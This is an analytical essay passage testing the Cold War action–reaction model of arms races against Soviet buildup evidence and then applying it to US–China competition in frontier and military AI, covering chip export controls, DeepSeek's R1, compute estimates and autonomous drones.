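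Virtually all of the same officials said they had believed the United States was preparing for a first strike. Satellite photographs showed that American missile silos were fairly close together and had relatively little protection, and the high command concluded that missiles so easy to destroy must be meant for a first strike. This counts against Rathjens's suspicion in 1972 that Soviet leaders weren't very worried about an American attack, but it fits his original argument that each side assumes the worst when the purpose of the other's weapons is unclear.

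Hines and his colleagues concluded that the Soviet Union had responded to American advances in technology, but that the needs of its own industry mainly drove the number of weapons it built. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, wasn't persuaded about industry's role. One weakness of the study is that it relied on interviews given years later, in which military officers may have preferred to blame industry.

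Podvig's documents support Hines, though. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, the Soviet leadership fought over its missile plans in a dispute nicknamed the "small civil war". It could keep its vulnerable missiles, which were useful mainly for striking first, or build a force that could survive an attack and retaliate. It chose the second option and put missiles with MIRVs in hardened silos. This looks like a response to American capabilities, but the Soviet Union then built three different MIRV-carrying missiles, largely to satisfy the design bureaus and keep down the cost of converting silos. Podvig thinks inertia in the military-industrial complex was the main force behind the buildup. Probably, foreign threats strongly influenced the kind of force the Soviet Union wanted, and domestic politics had more influence on how much of it the factories produced.

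According to the CIA's *Watching the Bear*, American intelligence estimates almost never considered that Soviet programs might be partly a reaction to American ones.

Some writers argued that technology itself drove the arms race, because countries build whatever they can. Wohlstetter responded by listing projects that the American government cancelled after spending heavily on them, including a nuclear-powered aircraft, the B-70 bomber and the Skybolt missile. Technical possibility was therefore not enough on its own, though it may still have mattered for weapons like MIRVs, which worked, were relatively cheap and had powerful supporters.

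### Would the Soviet Union have returned restraint?

Harold Brown, President Carter's Secretary of Defense, told a House committee in 1979 that Soviet spending had not responded to American restraint: "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build". In Richardson's equations, this means the second side's reaction coefficient, l, is zero. Brown supported arms control, so his remark is harder to dismiss as lobbying for weapons.

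He was talking about money, however. American strategic budgets had fallen, but a Soviet planner counting warheads would have seen the American total rise throughout the period. Continued Soviet building therefore can't show how the Soviet Union would have responded if the United States had also stopped adding warheads.

The ABM Treaty of 1972 should be a better test. If Rathjens was right, limiting defences should have slowed the growth of offensive forces, but it did not. According to Podvig's figures, the Soviet Union had 1,293 ICBMs in 1972, each with a single warhead. By 1985 it had 1,397 ICBMs, and the number of warheads had risen fivefold to about 6,450.

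This is a poor test of restraint because the 1972 accords limited launchers and defences but not MIRVs. The United States was already deploying MIRVs and continued to do so, so it showed no restraint for the Soviet Union to match in the area where Soviet forces grew fastest. The Soviet Union had also begun developing its three new missiles in 1969 and 1970, before the treaty. Huntington had warned that limits on quality could lead to competition in numbers. Here the reverse happened, as the governments capped the number of launchers and competed in what each launcher could carry.

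The treaty does more damage to Rathjens's model as evidence about the United States. Rathjens had already noted that the MIRV program outlasted work on the Soviet ABM, and the treaty made it even harder to call MIRVs a reaction. The Air Force and Navy were installing the weapons by then, and the programs may have had other justifications and supporters. A defender of the model could say that cautious planners wanted MIRVs in case the Soviet Union pulled out of the treaty, but this seems less likely.

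The two governments had other reasons for signing the treaty besides breaking a chain of reactions. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) describes several aims that the Nixon administration combined in negotiating it. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers also used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance. Their behaviour afterwards is therefore a poor guide to what the kind of freeze Rathjens wanted would have done.

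Franklin Miller, a former Defense Department and White House official, offers a clearer example. He told Trachtenberg and colleagues that Moscow didn't follow when the United States later reduced its ICBMs to one warhead each. This time the United States had given up what it wanted its rival to give up. This is only one case, and most of the reduction came after the Cold War, but it counts against the idea that rivals automatically return restraint.

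### What the two camps want

The dispute has lasted half a century because it affects which weapons the United States buys. Rathjens and later Paul Warnke, Carter's chief arms negotiator, used the action–reaction model to argue against new systems and for negotiated limits. Michael Krepon, writing for Arms Control Wonk, still considered action and reaction a regular part of the superpower competition. He thought the pattern was strongest around 1970, when MIRVs and missile defences were maturing, and again about a decade later, when both sides deployed new intermediate-range missiles.

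The National Institute for Public Policy, the American think tank that published the study by Trachtenberg and colleagues, wants to protect the current program to replace US nuclear forces. It says the program's opponents are reviving a 1960s argument that history has disproved. Costlow and colleagues also want the United States to make "hedging" against unexpected threats an official role for its nuclear weapons again. They point out that China kept a small arsenal for decades while the superpowers built enormous ones, and began expanding it rapidly only after the American stockpile had shrunk by more than 80%.

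Trachtenberg and colleagues concede that the superpowers influenced each other. They dispute the claim that the United States led a mindless race and could have ended it by holding back. They say they found no evidence that American restraint produced restraint elsewhere, and that American inaction often prompted the other side to act. But that would be a reaction too, though the opposite of the one Rathjens expected, and it is hard to reconcile with Miller's view, which they quote approvingly, that the Russians don't react to the United States at all. If the Soviet Union built more because it saw a chance to get ahead, American planners needed to think about its reactions just as carefully as Rathjens did.

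## Does the model fit US–China competition in AI and military AI?

Rathjens wrote about governments that bought weapons, but private companies build most frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), mainly to sell to ordinary customers. These companies accumulate chips, data centres, trained models and know-how, and a government that wants them to accumulate more or less has to pay them, persuade them or forbid them. Military AI (AI used in weapons, targeting, intelligence or command) is closer to what Rathjens described, because defence ministries decide what to buy.

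This difference is the main reason many scholars avoid the phrase "AI arms race". Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that scholars tend not to see the overall competition as an arms race, because AI has uses across the economy, but they accept that it could include a race in military AI. Whether the action–reaction mechanism applies is a separate question, since two countries can react to each other over chips as well as over missiles.

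### Chip controls

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, arguing that China could use them to build better weapons and speed up military decisions. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such chips. The United States was responding to what China might become able to do, which is the kind of reaction Rathjens described.

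China's response is harder to isolate, because China was already trying to make its own chips. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, and its "Made in China 2025" plan, published in 2015, set targets for self-sufficiency. The fund raised about 139 billion yuan in its first round, 204 billion in its second (2019) and 344 billion in its third (2024). The increase between rounds rose from 47% to 69% after the controls. But the second round had also followed American sanctions, on the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei, and nobody knows how large the third would have been without American pressure. The controls may have had more effect on Chinese buyers, who had preferred Nvidia's chips and now had a reason to accept domestic ones.

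The United States tightened its export controls on 2 December 2024, and a day later China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and weapons makers use. China's ban was clearly a reaction, but each government was trying to shrink the other's stock and had added nothing to its own.

The Richardson model has no term for export controls, but one can be added. Suppose the controls subtract a constant r from the rate at which the second side's stock grows. The constant pressure on that side falls from h to h − r, which has the same effect in the equations as making it more content. In the earlier example, where both sides settle at 20, setting r at 6 brings the second side down to 12 and the first side to 16. But if the controls also frighten or anger the second side enough to raise h by 6, both sides end up back at 20, and if h rises by more than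 that, the second side ends up with more than 20. American arguments over chip controls are largely about which of these is happening.

China's response to looser controls is also ambiguous. In July 2025 the United States let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. About two weeks later, Chinese regulators summoned the company over alleged security risks in the chip. China seems to want its own chips whatever the United States does. But the regulators cited proposals by American lawmakers to put tracking in exported chips, so the summons could also be called a reaction. Albert Wohlstetter's complaint that the action–reaction idea was a tautology applies here.

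### DeepSeek's R1 and the American response

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American models on reasoning tasks. The dates only weakly support the common claim that the American spending that followed was a response to R1.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 January | Microsoft says it will spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its financial year |
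| 20 January | DeepSeek releases R1 |
| 21 January | OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announce Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in data centres over four years |
| 23 January | President Trump signs an executive order on American leadership in AI |
| 24 January | Meta says it will invest $60–65 billion during the year |
| 27 January | Nvidia loses nearly $600 billion in market value as investors react to R1 |
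| 15 April | Nvidia discloses that it now needs a licence to sell the H20 to China |

The companies announced Stargate one day after R1 came out and six days before R1 shook the markets, so planning for its $500 billion of data centres must have begun before R1's release. A defender of Rathjens's model could say that the American companies were reacting to Chinese progress they expected, since DeepSeek had published a strong model in December. But Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI were also competing with each other, and they would probably have spent most of this money even if DeepSeek hadn't existed.

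The H20 restriction looks more like a government reaction, because members of Congress had cited DeepSeek when they called for tighter controls. It lasted about three months. The quickest response came from OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, praised R1 on 27 January and promised to bring forward some releases. Four days later the company released a new reasoning model, o3-mini, but it had already promised to do so by the end of January.

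R1 was partly a response to an American model. In September 2024 OpenAI had shown with its o1 model that long reasoning before an answer greatly improves performance on hard problems, and DeepSeek produced a similar model within four months. OpenAI also said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a practice called distillation. Chinese capability therefore rose with American capability, as the term lx in Richardson's equations requires, but it rose through learning and copying, which don't depend on fear. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Either rivalry or published research could have narrowed the gap.

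Estimating reaction coefficients for frontier AI requires separating these two effects with very little data. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the present competition has lasted about four years, roughly as long as the period Richardson tested. A researcher would also have to choose whether to measure spending, chips or model performance, which can move in different directions.

AI may also endanger the country that builds it. In Richardson's equations, a side's own arms cost money but don't otherwise harm it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between racing to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and pausing. Racing carries an assumed 15% risk of a catastrophe that hurts both sides. In a simple case where a state is certain to win if nothing goes wrong, a safe win counts as 1, and a catastrophe does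 harm C, racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15C, which is negative once C is greater than about 5.7. A state that believed the harm would be that large would stop even if its rival kept racing, whereas in Richardson's equations a rival's growing arsenal always adds to the pressure to arm. In the paper's model, the danger of a race is greatest when the two states are close to parity, because each then has the most to gain by cutting corners.

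### Is China racing to superintelligence?

American politicians and companies often assume that US–China competition in AI is a race. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most cognitive tasks. OpenAI told the White House in March 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030.

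Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the US–China AI race is mostly an American story. They don't see the secrecy and tight technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they say China doesn't obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it wants to reach superintelligence first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, who calls the story "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They also doubt that the United States has consistently been racing, since it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls and agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much better chip than the H20.

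China's published plans fit this view. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mainly about getting people and industries to use AI, with a target of over 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027. But a government that was racing might well keep quiet about it, as the United States did in 1942, so the lack of public statements is weak evidence.

The best evidence on the other side comes from Chinese companies. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued against a one-sided American moratorium by pointing to Alibaba. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, had announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by over $53 billion of investment. Roussel and colleagues place his announcement shortly after a public call in October 2025 to prohibit superintelligence, but Wu gave the speech in late September, so he wasn't answering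 that call. His roadmap does show that a large Chinese company wants to build superintelligence, but Alibaba isn't the Chinese state, and much of the money is for cloud computing that it would need anyway.

*How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who writes low-level code for AI chips. Liu expects AI to do this as well as he does within a year. He keeps working because other companies would build the same models if he stopped, and he calls this a "cruel arms race". He also says he doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. His reasoning fits the action–reaction model, with companies in place of countries, though one engineer's post can't establish what drives a whole industry.

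Chinese companies are probably pursuing superintelligence, but there is much less evidence that the Chinese government has made it a national goal. Rendall and colleagues worry that American talk of a race could lead the government to do so.

Domestic interests complicate the model's fit, as they did in the Cold War. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, described in 2023 how American companies used the race with China to resist antitrust and privacy laws. Mark Zuckerberg's photographed notes for a 2018 congressional hearing included the line "break up strengthens Chinese companies". When AI Now wrote, China had been fining its own technology giants and tightening its data protection rules, so the picture of an unregulated rival was wrong. Abiri finds the same argument in the 2025 campaign for a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the House passed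 but Congress did not enact. The companies may believe in the threat, but they would have reason to mention China even if they didn't.

Rivals may also be suspicious of restraint. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in September 2026, the state newspaper China Daily described the proposal as an attempt "to blunt China's AI advance", according to Morales (2026), in *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. The suspicion had some basis, since Anthropic was ahead. An offer to slow down may therefore not reduce a rival's fears at all.

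### Counting a rival's AI

The United States could count Soviet missile silos by satellite. The nearest equivalent for frontier AI is to count a country's chips, estimate how much computation they can perform, and infer what models it could train.

Anthropic's disclosures in December 2026 undermine the last step. In IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from a Chinese technology news site, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that outsiders generally overestimate how much computation the company uses for training, and that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Performing 10²⁶ operations in 90 days takes about 32,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed, while 10²⁵ operations takes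 about 3,200.

If outsiders overestimated the computation used to reach a known level of capability, they underestimated what a given number of chips can do. This matters for judging China, whose main handicap is chips. Suppose training a model takes 10²⁶ operations today and a rival can manage only 10²⁵. If better algorithms cut the requirement threefold each year, and the rival learns of them, it will be able to train an equally good model in about two years. If the algorithms cut the requirement tenfold each year, it will be able to do so in one year.

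The figures don't show that Chinese laboratories are already this efficient. According to IT之家, McCandlish said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. He also said computing power remains an important foundation for AI research. Companies need chips to test ideas and serve users as well as to do the final training run, so a country with ten times as many chips still has a large advantage, though it's hard to say how large.

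Measuring the models themselves is no simpler. One candidate measure is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before developers train it further by rewarding good answers. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls it an excellent research tool in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) but sees drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit on AI. In Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, three successive Claude models have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a better loss than its o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so ranking the two by loss alone would put them in the wrong order.

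Uncertainty about algorithms leaves a lot of room for worst-case analysis. If American analysts know the number of Chinese chips to within a factor of two and the efficiency of Chinese algorithms to within a factor of ten, the strongest plausible program is 20 times as powerful as the weakest. The planners Rathjens described faced a similar range of estimates for missile defences, and they bought enough weapons to overcome the strongest defence in that range.

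Much of the secrecy is commercial. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, got unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. A foreign government knows even less unless its spying succeeds. But DeepSeek published R1's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone in the United States could download and test it, which the Pentagon could never do with the Soviet SS-9 missile. American analysts can therefore know a released Chinese model very well and still know little about what its developer will build next.

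### Drones and autonomous weapons

American and Chinese defence officials cite each other's military efforts. In November 2014 Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced an effort to develop robotics, autonomous systems and other new technology, because Russia and China had been modernising their forces to reduce America's technological advantage. In its 2019 defence white paper, the Chinese government accused the United States of seeking "absolute military superiority" through innovation and warned of a growing technological gap. It added that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". Chinese strategists call this "intelligentized" warfare and expect AI to be central to command as well as to weapons.

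In August 2023, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a program to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. She said it was meant to overcome China's biggest advantage, its mass of ships, missiles and people. This is one of the clearest reactions in the competition, but it was a response to China's mass rather than its AI. If x and y stood for each country's autonomous weapons, an estimate of k would miss this reaction, just as a count of launchers misses the American response to Moscow's interceptors. By the deadline, the Pentagon had reportedly received hundreds of systems instead of thousands.

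Officials have good reason to name a rival even when they want a weapon for other purposes, as Nixon's officials did with Safeguard. Replicator's purchases are at least consistent with officials' references to China. Small armed drones that can cross water in large numbers make sense for defending Taiwan, and they threatened the budgets of some established programs, so it's hard to see Replicator as just a favour to the usual contractors.

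The war in Ukraine is the main competing explanation. Hicks cited it in the same speech as evidence of what small commercial technology could do. In July 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth began a memo on drones by noting that they had caused most of that year's casualties in Ukraine, and then turned to the millions that America's adversaries were building. Armies with no part in the US–China rivalry have also been buying drones since 2022, as one would expect if they had all drawn the same lesson from the war. Smith raised a similar objection to Richardson's test.

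Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, treat wars like this one as a cause of great-power competition. They think such wars are likely to speed up military AI competition, because the fighting shows what works and spreads that knowledge, including through exchanges among China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. They say they are judging the direction of the effect, not its size.

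Hagel's effort and the Chinese white paper both came before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, so the war can't have started the competition. The emphasis on thousands of cheap drones came afterwards. Without the war, the United States would probably still have built autonomous weapons against China, but fewer and more expensive ones.

It is less clear whether the model fits the Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command. Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026 to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one headquarters, and an internal memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for it to begin operating. The mission statement, quoted in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), is about building affordable unmanned systems quickly and "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying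 expensive weapons with cheap ones. Hegseth named the project after the battle of Agincourt, where English longbowmen beat armoured French knights. The mission statement doesn't name a rival, but it needn't, and China may still be the main reason for the command. The published reasons, however, have more to do with the Pentagon's own slowness and with what cheap drones can now do.

Frontier AI could also lead a rival to react by building more nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues describe fears that advanced AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or create an impenetrable missile defence. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, thinks countermeasures would defeat such attempts even if the AI were superintelligent. A Chinese planner can't test that claim any better than a Soviet planner could test Safeguard, and a cautious one might want more warheads long before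 such AI existed.
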